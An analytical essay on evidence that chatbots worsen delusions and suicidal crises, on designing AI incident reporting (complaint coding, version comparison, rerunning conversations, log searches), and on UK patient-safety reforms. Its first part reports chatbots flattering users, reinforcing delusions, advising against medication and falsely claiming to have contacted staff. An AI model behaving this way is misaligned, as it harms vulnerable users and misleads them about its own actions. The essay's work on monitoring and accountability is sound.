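### Delusions and suicidal crises

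Reports that chatbots have harmed people's mental health are much harder to settle. In 2023 Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested that conversations with chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, in which someone loses touch with reality. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review that describes his hypothesis, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is a description, not an established diagnosis.

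In March 2025 a mother in Utah told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator, that ChatGPT was advising her delusional son not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She could not find a phone number for OpenAI. Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'* published her complaint and several others obtained under freedom of information law. The FTC had received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year, many about other problems, such as cancelling a subscription or burned skin from following its advice on cleaning a washing machine. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* later counted about 200 complaints about the major AI companies combined.

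The FTC had removed identifying details, so Gizmodo could not verify any of the complaints, and some include claims that can't be true. One person in North Carolina wrote that OpenAI had stolen their "soulprint". Two others reported that ChatGPT had admitted to wrongdoing, in one case to deceiving users by design. These admissions aren't evidence of wrongdoing, because a chatbot can produce one for a user who keeps pressing for it.

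But officials would be wrong to dismiss these complaints. If a chatbot does strengthen people's delusions, some of the people it harms will still be deluded when they complain, and their complaints will sound like these. One of the two people who reported a confession also said that ChatGPT had falsely claimed to have contacted human staff and saved their work. OpenAI could have checked that in the transcript in a few minutes.

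### What OpenAI's estimates count

For years OpenAI's standard safety tests had covered suicide and self-harm. It added other mental health emergencies, and emotional dependence on the chatbot, in October 2025, about seven months after the Utah complaint. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also gave the company's first estimates of how many users showed signs of trouble. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted two of them into numbers of people, using OpenAI's total of more than 800 million weekly users. The same conversion works for emotional attachment:

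| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added up. They are also uncertain, because OpenAI's system can't catch most of the real cases without some false alarms. Suppose 400,000 of the 800 million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag 320,000 real cases and about 240,000 false ones, so more than 40% of its roughly 560,000 flags would be wrong.

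Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, including many of those who are in crisis in any given week. The estimate counts what users write, not how the chatbot responds. A man who describes his plan to kill himself and gets a helpline number counts the same as a man whom the chatbot encourages.

Comparisons between people who use chatbots a lot and people who don't are hard to interpret because the two groups differ to begin with. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those with signs of psychosis risk were no more likely than the rest to have tried chatbots, but they were more likely to use them intensively, with odds ratios between 1.7 and 2.6 depending on the measure. A survey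 taken at one moment can't show whether symptoms lead people to chatbots or chatbots worsen symptoms.

This is another case of confounding, and it could be large. Suppose 28% of young adults are at elevated risk, as in the survey, and 2% of them have a psychotic episode in the next year, compared with 0.1% of the rest. If 40% of the at-risk group and 25% of the rest are heavy users, heavy users would have about 1.5 times the risk of other young adults even if chatbots had no effect.

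### Patients, chat logs and lawsuits

Doctors have begun to publish individual cases. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes probably the first case in a peer-reviewed journal, that of a woman with no history of psychosis who developed delusions during intense chatbot use. Other cases have an obvious alternative explanation. The patient in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* had taken drugs. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur who had a fever and had not slept for a week. Her parents found thousands of messages in which a chatbot had suggested, among other things, that she had supernatural powers.

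Larger studies use hospital records. Østergaard's team searched the notes of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and, according to Aarhus University's *New research*, found 38 whose illness a chatbot seemed to have made worse. That is about 0.07%, which matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania only by coincidence, because the two figures measure different things in different groups. The Danish figure is probably too low, since it includes only cases that staff wrote down. Mentions of harm rose over time, which Østergaard thinks was partly because staff had become more aware of chatbots, a form of stimulated reporting.

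In the United States, clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients after seeing more people with delusions about AI. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that they found psychosis linked to AI was rare overall. Dolan's *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (2026) reports that 61% of the cases were patients having their first episode. This could mean that chatbots help bring on psychosis in people who had never had it. It could also reflect age, because psychotic illnesses usually begin between the late teens and the mid-twenties, and people that age are among the keenest users of chatbots.

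Østergaard's team cautioned that its Danish study did not document a direct causal link. But *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (OECD, 2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary of the study, states that chatbot use had "directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides. Anyone counting the monitor's entries would count this one as an established harm.

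Chat logs are better evidence of what the chatbot did. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusions, including dangerous ones. The users were already known to be delusional, so the logs can't show how common this is or what would have happened to them without a chatbot. Of the seven articles on AI psychosis in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, six were conceptual. The seventh tested chatbots with simulated users and found that the chatbots reinforced the users' delusions to varying degrees, particularly when the user only hinted at them.

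Lawsuits have multiplied faster than studies. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. On 14 October 2026, eight US states announced separate suits against OpenAI over a range of alleged illegal conduct. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the states share the same lawyers and that the complaints contain long identical passages. The eight suits should therefore count as closer to one accusation than eight, for the same reason that drug agencies remove duplicate reports.

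This evidence makes it likely that chatbots have made some people's delusions worse. The logs show chatbots agreeing with delusions, OpenAI has explained how training can make a model too agreeable, and doctors in several countries have described patients who fit this pattern. It is unknown how often this happens or whether a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Østergaard thinks enough is known to warn people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, that using chatbots is risky. That seems right, since the warning would do little harm if he were wrong.

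### Why some gaps closed in days

OpenAI and Anthropic corrected the faults in their models in days or weeks, whereas regulators took years to act on warnings about valproate and mesh. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can compare this week's answers with last week's, but a woman with a mesh implant may develop pain years after the operation. An update also reaches millions of people almost at once, so complaints about it arrive together. The provider can often read the conversation that went wrong, while regulators could not do the same with a GP consultation.

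The companies could also fix their software, whereas a surgeon often can't remove mesh completely and nothing can undo a baby's exposure to valproate. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, and the Claude faults went away after Anthropic's corrections, which confirmed that it had found the right causes. But if someone had stopped taking their medication because the flattering model approved of the idea, restoring the old version did not make them well again.

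The gap remains for mental health, where the comparison with valproate is much closer. The harm may build up over months, it resembles illnesses that people have anyway, and the relevant outcome happens outside the conversation. OpenAI estimated that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 had cut the share of unsatisfactory answers in mental health conversations by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's found 39% to 52% fewer bad ones, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Both results describe the answers, and OpenAI did not report whether the people who received them got better. Finding that out would require following users after they closed the chat.

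## How should an AI incident system search complaints and weigh them against usage statistics?

An AI provider usually learns what happened after a chat ended only if someone reports it. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a system that collects people's reports about one specific AI product, pools them over time and acts when a pattern appears. They know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI. A working procedure therefore has to borrow steps from drug safety and add checks that are possible only with software. Jessica Dai, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, also led three studies that test parts of the idea on data.

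Staff would receive the complaint, categorize it, remove duplicates, compare product versions and read the cases behind anything unusual. They would then rerun the reported conversation many times, search the logs for similar answers, and decide what to do.

### What the form should ask

Software can fill in much of the form. When the woman in Leeds reports the chatbot's advice about valproate, the software can record the model, its version, the date, the features she had switched on and, if she agrees, the transcript. She has to add that she followed the advice, what happened next, and whether anything else might explain the seizure, because the provider can't know these things.

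The form should also ask what happened when the person stopped using the chatbot. This matters little in her case, because a single answer harmed her, but it matters a lot for the man who lost his friends, his sleep and his job over nine months. If he slept normally after two weeks without the chatbot and stopped sleeping when he went back to it, his report would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot was the cause, as with a drug reaction that returns when the patient restarts the drug.

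A user's sister may report the harm with no access to his chats and only a rough idea of the dates. She couldn't complete a form that requires a transcript. Sidhu and colleagues mention a simple way to handle vague dates, by letting people mark each one as known, estimated or unknown.

Transcripts can contain medical and family secrets, and removing names may not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that had supposedly been made safe. Users should be able to choose which messages to send, and the provider should tell them on the form how long it will keep those messages.

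### Coding without an agreed list of harms

Drug agencies code reports with a shared medical dictionary, but AI incident reporting has no equivalent. According to Sidhu and colleagues, some lists of categories classify why a system failed and others classify the harm it did. The AI Incident Database hosts several lists but has not applied any of them to all its entries.

Staff can start by giving each report two codes, one for what the chatbot did (such as giving dangerous medical advice) and one for what happened to the person (such as a seizure and a fracture). They should also keep the person's own words, so that they can recode old reports when a new kind of harm is recognized.

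*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows the need for recoding. The study covers 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Software sorted the posts into topics, and a statistical test checked whether a topic had become more common. Run on the old posts in order, the test would have raised an alert about people using ChatGPT for therapy by 29 October 2024, about six months before the flattering GPT-4o update caused a public row. But this worked only with topics the software had relearned in April 2024. With the topics it had learned from posts up to March 2023, the test never raised an alert.

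The researchers chose to track therapy because they already knew it had become important. Posts thanking ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, and about a fifth of the therapy posts described a benefit. So the alert was a good reason to study how people were using the product, but not evidence of harm. Reddit users also tend to be younger, better educated and more often male than the general population.

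### Counting people, and what silence means

One person may press the thumbs-down button five times, write to customer support and fill in the form, and her sister may report the same conversation. Staff should count all of these as one case. If each report includes the conversation's identifier, software can merge most duplicates, which is easier than matching Yellow Card reports by age and symptoms.

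*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors' written comments about an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical appointment and writes the doctor's notes, in a large US hospital system. The comments covered 467 of 50,123 appointments, and one doctor had sent 151 of them. The largest group of safety comments was about errors involving medicines. The next largest was about sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented so often. Counting comments would have suggested that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine, but the comments showed only that one specialist had found problems there.

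Of the 470 doctors, 415 sent no comments. Their notes may still have contained errors, because a doctor can correct an error without reporting it. For the same reason, the share of appointments that produced a comment (0.93%) doesn't measure how often the notes were wrong.

A lack of complaints puts an upper limit on how many people were harmed only if somebody knows how often harmed people complain. If 1% do, a fault that harms 100 people has about a 37% chance of producing no complaints, and one that harms 300 has a 5% chance. If only one in 1,000 complains, a fault that harms 3,000 people has the same 5% chance.

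When people can't tell that they were harmed, a lack of complaints doesn't show that no one was. If wrong advice about a tax form cost 200,000 people £40 each, most of them would never find out. To catch errors like this, staff have to check a random sample of the AI's answers, whether or not anyone complains.

### Organised complaints and trivial ones

Dai, Raji and colleagues worry about review bombing, in which a crowd posts hostile reviews to damage a product. An organised group could easily send a few hundred complaints about a chatbot. Unlike a drug agency, the chatbot's provider can detect a forged transcript by checking whether its own servers hold the conversation.

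A genuine conversation will match even if the user provoked the bad answer on purpose, as some people did when they posted examples of flattery in April 2025. It shows what the model can write, but not how often ordinary users see such answers. Complaints with identical wording aren't necessarily fraudulent, since people with the same genuine problem often copy one another's letters. Staff can treat a batch of them as one claim and test it.

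Trivial complaints are a bigger practical problem. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues draw on American reporting systems for public health, transport and digital security to warn that broad criteria overwhelm agencies with low-priority reports. They recommend that compulsory reporting start with a few narrowly defined, severe events and that voluntary reporting cover the rest. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) add that officials need a way to revise such thresholds as the technology changes.

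Narrow criteria make sense for what companies must report, but a public form should accept everything, because a user who has noticed a new kind of problem won't find it on a list of criteria. Software should then sort the reports by likely seriousness, with the same spot checks that a drug agency would need.

### Comparing one version with another

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and each week one in 10,000 of them, or 10,000 people, abruptly stops a prescribed medicine because the chatbot told them to. If an update doubles that rate, another 10,000 people a week will do the same.

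If 1% of these people complain, the company will receive 200 complaints a week instead of 100. If it gets 50,000 complaints a week in total, the extra 100 will be a 0.2% rise, and probably nobody will notice. But if staff have coded the complaints by subject, they will be able to see that those about stopping medicines have doubled. A count that averages 100 would usually stay between about 80 and 120 if it varied only by chance.

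Drug agencies compare a drug's reports with reports about other drugs. People use a chatbot for almost everything, and few companies have a range of similar products to compare it with, so the best comparison is usually with reports about its earlier versions.

The number of complaints equals the number of users, multiplied by the share who are harmed, multiplied by the share of those who complain. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count does not separate these three factors. In this example, a news story that doubled the share who complain would also produce 200 complaints, with no change in the harm. If the company hid the form in an obscure menu and halved the share who complain, it would get 100 complaints a week even though the harm had doubled.

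Growth in use matters too. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm in the United States rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which people sought support with either problem rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to a third. The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. If they are right, chatbots became safer per conversation while the number of harmful conversations grew. A company could truthfully report only the lower rate even though more people needed its help.

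Releasing an update to a random tenth of users first avoids much of this confusion. In the invented example, 10 million people would have the new version, and about 20 of them would complain in the first week. The 90 million with the old version would send about 90 complaints, or 10 for every 10 million users. A news story would raise both rates together, so the new version's would still be twice as high. If the new version were no worse than the old one, the chance of 20 or more complaints would be about 0.35%. A company that tracked 300 kinds of harm, each with about 10 expected complaints, would get about one false alarm a week, which is manageable if the next check is quick.

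This method works badly for slow harms. Valproate is the same substance now as in 1972, so researchers could collect cases for decades. A man who declines over nine months may have used 40 weekly versions of a chatbot, and staff won't learn what happened to him by comparing one week with the next. They also need to compare longer periods and features that persist across versions, such as the chatbot's memory of past conversations.

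### Finding the group that suffers most

A harm may fall mainly on one group of users. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, which compares a group's share of the complaints with its share of the users. For example, if people over 65 make up 10% of a chatbot's users, the company could test whether they send more than 20% of the complaints about some harm, which is twice their share of users.

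One version of the test works like a series of bets, starting with £1. Each complaint from someone over 65 increases the money by 80%, and each complaint from anybody else reduces it by 20%. If people over 65 send exactly 20% of the complaints, the bets are fair, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. If they send half of the complaints, two complaints typically multiply the money by 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44, and it passes £290 after about 31 complaints.

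The chance of ever turning £1 into £290 through fair bets is at most one in 290. If a company checks 29 groups and raises an alarm when the bets on any group reach £290, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however long it keeps checking. This addresses the repeated-checking problem that drug agencies face. The real test adjusts the size of the bets as complaints arrive.

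The researchers tried their tests on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and fed in the reports in the order they had arrived. The tests always flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and how strict it was. Those reports had arrived by dates between 22 February and 20 April 2021, before studies confirmed the pattern. But the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, so the results show that the tests can quickly find who is most at risk from a suspected harm, not that they can find an unsuspected one.

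For a second trial, the researchers used real decisions on 2019 mortgage applications at three large US lenders. Nobody had collected complaints from rejected applicants, so the researchers simulated the complaints. In one simulation, 90% of rejected applicants with healthy finances complained, and the share fell to 10% among those with the weakest finances. In another, the pattern was reversed, so most complaints came from people whom the lenders had good reason to refuse.

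At its most sensitive setting, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 638 complaints in the first simulation and 403 in the second. In both, the lenders had refused healthy applicants in the group the test flagged about 1.7 times as often as average, so the test coped with some misleading complaints. At its strictest setting, however, it needed thousands of complaints, and more than 16,000 in the first simulation. Pooling complaints helps most with harms that one person can't detect alone. For example, a rejected applicant can't tell from one letter whether a lender treats people like her unfairly.

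Some groups also complain more readily than others. If people over 65 send three times as many complaints as their share of usage would predict, but are twice as likely as the average user to complain when harmed, their risk of harm is 1.5 times the average. The company can't tell from complaints alone how readily a group complains, so it has to estimate this, for example by surveying users, or state its assumption.

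### What an A/B test can detect

The company might reply that it tested the update on a random group of users and found nothing wrong. Whether that is reassuring depends on the size of the test and on what it measured. To detect a rise from one to two in 10,000, each group needs roughly this many people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.0001 and p₂ is 0.0002. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a rise of this size four times out of five. The test needs about 235,000 people in each group, of whom about 24 would come to harm with the old version and 47 with the new one. With 20,000 people in each group, the numbers would be two and four, a difference too small to tell from chance.

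A company with 100 million users can easily run a test on 470,000 people. Measuring the harm is harder, because people stop taking their medication offline, where the company can't see it. If only one in ten of them later mentions it in a chat, the company will need about 2.35 million people in each group to detect the same doubling. A two-week test will miss harm that takes two months to appear, however many people it includes.

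Average satisfaction is even less useful. Suppose the update raises it from 4.20 to 4.25 out of 5. If each of the 10,000 extra people harmed had given a score of 1 instead of 4.25, the average would have fallen by about 0.0003. A higher average is good evidence that most users like the update, but it can't refute a report of a rare harm. To do that, the company would have to count cases of the harm in a large enough group.

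### Running the conversation again

An AI provider can check a complaint by sending the same messages to the same version of its model thousands of times without risk to anyone, whereas no regulator could give valproate to a pregnant woman again to see whether it harmed another baby.

The incident system has to test a reported question many times because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the updated model gives the dangerous answer about medicines 2% of the time. An engineer who asks the question once has a 98% chance of not seeing that answer, and may conclude that the user was mistaken. It takes about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once. If 300 attempts produce none, the true rate is probably below 1%, but if 2 million people a week ask that kind of question, a 1% rate would still mean 20,000 dangerous answers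 a week.

The older version should get the same test, because it may have had the same fault. If 5,000 attempts on each version produce 50 dangerous answers from the old one and 100 from the new one, the update has almost certainly made dangerous answers more common. Another model can grade the answers first, and a doctor can check a sample of its grades.

Staff should also reword the question, since a fault that appears with only one phrasing affects fewer people. Long conversations are harder to repeat because what the user writes depends on the chatbot's earlier answers. Staff can restart a long conversation from various points, but they can't replay the whole of it as it would have happened.

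Failing to reproduce a problem is weaker evidence than reproducing it. The questions that Anthropic misrouted in 2025 would have received normal answers on the right servers, and its staff struggled to reproduce the Claude Code complaints of 2026 partly because many employees used a different version. A provider that updates its product every week should therefore keep a working copy of each version, with its instructions and settings, for at least as long as people are likely to report problems with it.

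### Searching the logs

Once staff know what the dangerous answer looks like, software can search stored conversations for others like it and count them by version. The engineers need only the counts, so they don't have to read thousands of private chats. In the invented example, the search might find 20,000 such answers in the week before the update and 40,000 in the week after. If half of the people who got them followed the advice, that would account for the 10,000 and 20,000 people who stopped their medicine, but the company can't determine from the logs what share did.

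Analysing every conversation for broad patterns is different from searching for complaints. Anthropic's Clio system, as Dai, Raji and colleagues describe it, groups similar conversations and uses Claude to label the groups, with the aim of finding unexpected uses of the model. It could reveal that 2 million people a week ask about stopping a medicine, a figure that a complaints team lacks. It would probably not pick out the 2% of those conversations that went wrong, because they look so much like the others. Any system that protects privacy by hiding very small groups may also hide rare harms.

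For the invented product, the sources would give the following picture of the update:

| Source | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 200 in a week, against about 100 expected | The 99% of harmed people who said nothing |
| Log search | 40,000 dangerous answers in a week, against 20,000 | Who followed the advice, and what happened to them |
| Running the conversation again | A dangerous answer 2% of the time, against 1% | How many people ask the question, and faults on particular servers |
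| A/B test with 235,000 people in each group | About 47 people harmed, against 24, if it measured the harm | Anything that appears after the test ends |
| Average satisfaction | A rise from 4.20 to 4.25 | The whole problem |
| Survey of 20,000 users | About four people harmed, against two | Rare harms, though it would work well for common ones |

A complaints system cannot detect some harms. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and providers' own data for harms that are very common, and for those too private or diffuse for people to report.

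### From a cluster to a decision

The doubling in complaints is a reason to rerun the conversation and search the logs that same day. It doesn't yet prove the update is to blame, because a campaign or a news story could have caused the same increase. If the other checks support the complaints, the company has good evidence of what the chatbot is doing, but it still has to find out how badly people are being hurt.

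The company needn't wait for all this before acting. The less harm acting would do, the less sure the company needs to be. Suppose the update, if it is at fault, harms an extra 10,000 people a week, and going back to the old version for a week would be as bad for users as 500 of those injuries. Then the company should go back if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the update is to blame. A doubling of complaints among a random tenth of users would normally be enough evidence.

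Withdrawing a version can also harm users. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in the following week 1,332 posts on the ChatGPT forum complained about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. Dai, Garcia and colleagues found that at least 406 of these posts, about 30%, involved emotional support or attachment, although such uses made up less than 2% of ChatGPT messages. Some people had clearly come to rely on the old model, much as some patients rely on a drug. If withdrawing a version would be as bad for users as 6,000 of the injuries it causes, the threshold rises to 60%, and the company would do better to correct the dangerous answers and leave the rest unchanged.

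A low threshold also gives people a reason to manipulate it. If 100 extra complaints could bring back an old version, a few hundred people who prefer that version could send them. Checking that the conversations are genuine and rerunning some of them takes hours and removes most of the incentive.

The company should keep counting complaints after it restores the old version. If complaints about stopping medicines fall back to about 100 a week, that supports the suspicion that the update caused the rise, though less strongly if a news story was also fading. If they stay at 200, the update was probably not the cause, or not the only one, and staff need to look for others.

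## Who should judge the reports, and what should they have to do about them?

A provider could rerun a reported conversation, search its logs, confirm that its chatbot tells people to stop taking their medicines, and still do nothing. The UK's medicines committee made a similar choice in November 1974, when it had figures linking hormone pregnancy tests to birth defects and decided to wait. The Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review therefore wanted to change who hears reports of harm and what they have to do next.

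### What the Review wanted to change

The Review asked the regulators, NHS England and the health department how the three cases had happened, and none could explain it. Each had kept to its own remit. Even the National Director of Patient Safety was not responsible for the kind of slow, long-term harm that mesh and valproate caused.

Complaints were just as scattered. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, told the Review that two thirds of the complaints it had received in five years were not about a doctor, and some were about parking. After the Review, several organisations searched their old files. The GMC had completed 18 investigations into mesh since 2006 (including hernia mesh), five into valproate and none into Primodos. The health service ombudsman sampled 125 maternity complaints and found none that mentioned valproate. It had investigated two cases about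 mesh. The Patient Safety Commissioner's office estimates that pelvic mesh harmed around 10,000 patients, so nobody could have guessed the scale of the problem from either set of files.

The Review matched each failure with a remedy:

| What went wrong | What the Review proposed |
|---|---|
| Nobody watched the whole system on patients' behalf | An independent Patient Safety Commissioner, accountable to Parliament |
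| Regulators could put off a decision for years | Binding timescales for safety decisions, with published results |
| Experts judged patients' reports without the patients | A place for people who report harm in evaluating it |
| The public could not see reports about devices | A searchable public database covering medicines and devices |
| Expert advisers declared their own interests and nobody checked | Checks before appointment, and compulsory disclosure of industry payments |
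| Injured patients had to sue | A Redress Agency that pays compensation and pools the reports |

The concern about conflicts of interest applied to the regulator as well as to individual advisers. Drug companies' fees paid for most of the MHRA's work on medicines, and about 11% of the staff in its devices division had come from industry, many into decision-making jobs. The agency bars such staff from working on a former employer's products for at least two years. The Review accepted that a regulator needs people who know how companies work, but it did not think self-declaration was enough. Scotland's review of mesh had shown the problem, since companies had paid some of its clinical members, others were involved in litigation, and one surgeon had operated on a fellow member.

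The Redress Agency was the most ambitious idea. Manufacturers would pay a levy as a condition of selling in the UK, and patients would apply to one place. They would have to show that the harm was avoidable, but not that a particular doctor was to blame, so doctors would have less reason to keep quiet. Each claim would also serve as a report, because even applicants who had never heard of the Yellow Card scheme would have to describe the product and the injury. Claims would be a slow source of signals, because people usually claim once an injury is well established, and the money would attract some doubtful ones. Even so, an agency that received 300 claims about the same tape would have seen a pattern that no individual surgeon could see.

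### What the government accepted

In its *Government response to the report of the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review* (2021), the UK government accepted four of the nine main recommendations in full, including the Commissioner, and 46 of the 50 smaller actions in full or in principle. It rejected the Redress Agency and separate payment schemes for the three groups of patients.

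The government argued that ministers could already set up a compensation scheme whenever they thought one necessary, that a single point of access to existing schemes would not necessarily help patients, and that an agency might not make products safer because companies make many decisions globally. The last argument is reasonable where incentives are concerned, since a British levy is unlikely to change how an American company designs an implant, but it doesn't address the agency's other purpose of collecting reports. The argument that ministers could already act looks weaker now than it did in 2021, given how long valproate and mesh patients have since waited.

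The government never responded separately to the Review's case for binding timescales. The Review made that case in the body of its report but left it out of its numbered recommendations and list of actions, which the government answered item by item.

Patients took part in preparing the response. The government recruited a group of 14, which met seven times between February and June 2021. Marie Lyon, who chairs the association of hormone pregnancy test families, co-chaired it. But ministers had already announced in January that they had no plans for a Redress Agency. The Patient Reference Group (2021) called the lack of one "a massive failing". It also wanted compulsory reporting of harm and a public database, and a number of members dismissed the promised overhaul of the Yellow Card scheme as "PR and marketing".

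The MHRA has changed in some respects. In January 2021 the law began requiring companies to register devices before selling them in Great Britain, which addresses one of the clearest gaps in the mesh case. The agency also planned to put two patient representatives on every decision-making committee. After the dispute over the 2017 working group, the Review suggested that the agency's expert groups have an independent secretariat. The MHRA refused, saying that its staff take no part in the groups' discussions.

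### What the Commissioner can do

Henrietta Hughes, a GP, became the first Patient Safety Commissioner for England in 2022. She can't take up individual cases, but she can require organisations to give her information and to answer her recommendations by a deadline she sets.

The Patient Safety Commissioner's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) describes how regulators quickly sent pharmacists a national alert after patients told her that pharmacists were dispensing valproate without the proper warnings. She also helped to develop Martha's Rule, which lets hospital patients and their families call for an urgent review if they think the patient is getting worse. Between September 2024 and March 2026, hospitals received 13,481 calls under the rule, 72% of them from families and carers. In 4,336 of the calls (32%), the patient was deteriorating sharply.

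These figures show that people use the rule and that about a third of their calls concern something serious. They can't show how many patients the rule saved, because staff would have noticed some of the deteriorations anyway. Still, the rule is the clearest case in English healthcare of requiring somebody to act on a report. A mother who is worried about her child can get a second opinion without having to prove anything, and an unnecessary review uses few resources.

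Her work on compensation went much less well. The government asked her how to compensate patients harmed by valproate and mesh, and she answered in February 2024 with the Patient Safety Commissioner's *The Hughes Report* (2024). She proposed a fixed first payment, followed by a larger one based on need. Patient Safety Learning's *Patient Safety Commissioner pushes government on valproate redress* mentions a possible first payment of £100,000 for each valproate patient. The courts had not served patients well. Of 1,252 legal cases about mesh between 2014 and 2024, 356 ended in damages and 678 with nothing.

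By October 2025 she had no substantive reply, so for the first time she used her legal power to demand information. The minister answered on time, explaining that the health department had no authority to pay compensation, which was a matter for the Treasury and the prime minister's office. She wrote to the prime minister in March 2026 and had received no answer when her annual report went to press. In June a health minister told Parliament that the government was still considering her work, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sodium Valproate and Surgical Mesh Implants* (2026). Her annual report, published in July, complained of a "stark lack of Government response". The government replied later that year, and on 3 December she published her criticism of the reply, *Government’s long-awaited response on redress a missed opportunity*.

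Her power to demand information worked as designed, and she got a letter on time explaining that somebody else would have to decide. This let her expose the delay but not end it.

### Who the Commissioner answers to

The Review wanted the Commissioner to sit outside the healthcare system and answer to Parliament. In July 2025 Penny Dash, who had examined the many bodies responsible for patient safety, recommended that the MHRA host the Commissioner's office, and the government agreed. The health department still funds the office, but from 2026–27 the MHRA manages its budget day to day.

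The move puts the Commissioner inside one of the organisations she is supposed to hold to account. An MP asked how it would affect her ability to press for reform of the MHRA. The minister replied that the office "remains accountable to the Department", according to Parallel Parliament's *Patient Safety Commissioner* (2025). Hughes, however, describes herself as directly accountable to Parliament. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, had reservations about her credibility and independence after the move. In the Patient Safety Commissioner's *Read Statements from the PSC and MHRA*, Hughes welcomed the move as a "fantastic opportunity" and promised to remain independent.

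Both sides have a point. Being close to the people who read Yellow Cards should help her pass on concerns sooner, and her legal powers have not changed. Her latest annual report is scathing about ministers and warm about the MHRA. That may be because the MHRA had acted on her concerns while ministers had not yet replied about compensation, but readers can no longer be sure. Her three-year term creates a similar doubt. It ended in September 2025, after a period when it was unclear whether she would get another. A single longer term would remove any reason to go easy on whoever decides on renewal.

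### Who could receive reports about AI

The UK has no Commissioner for people harmed by AI. The nearest equivalent is the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up, with Hughes as deputy chair. It covers only healthcare and can only make recommendations. It received over 750 responses to its call for evidence and polled more than 12,000 people, who generally supported AI that helps clinicians but were less comfortable with AI that decides alone.

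A report about a chatbot could go to the provider, to a regulator, or to an independent body that has no power to punish anyone. The best-known independent body is in American aviation. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began asking pilots to report their own mistakes, but it could also suspend their licences, which gave them an obvious reason not to. The following year NASA, the space agency, took over receiving the reports. Its analysts may phone the reporter for details, and they remove names before publishing anything. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will normally not fine or suspend her, even if it learns of the violation some other way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, but it can alert those who can.

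| | Provider | Regulator | Independent body without enforcement powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to logs | Complete | Can demand them where the law allows | Only what reporters send or the provider shares |
| Independence | None | Good, unless it relies on industry for money or staff | Good, if its funding and appointments are secure |
| Speed | Can correct a fault in hours or days, but may take months to disclose it | Often months or years | Can send an alert in days, but can't make anyone act on it |
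| Willingness to report | Easy for users, risky for staff who disagree with managers | Open to users, but companies will be guarded | Probably the best for staff, if the law protects them |

The provider has to receive the reports, because nobody else can rerun the conversation and correct the product the same afternoon, but it can't be the only one that does. When users were complaining in public about an update that made its model flatter them, OpenAI reversed it within about a day. But it took at least 29 days to tell Australia's Medicare agency about a break-in that outsiders had not noticed.

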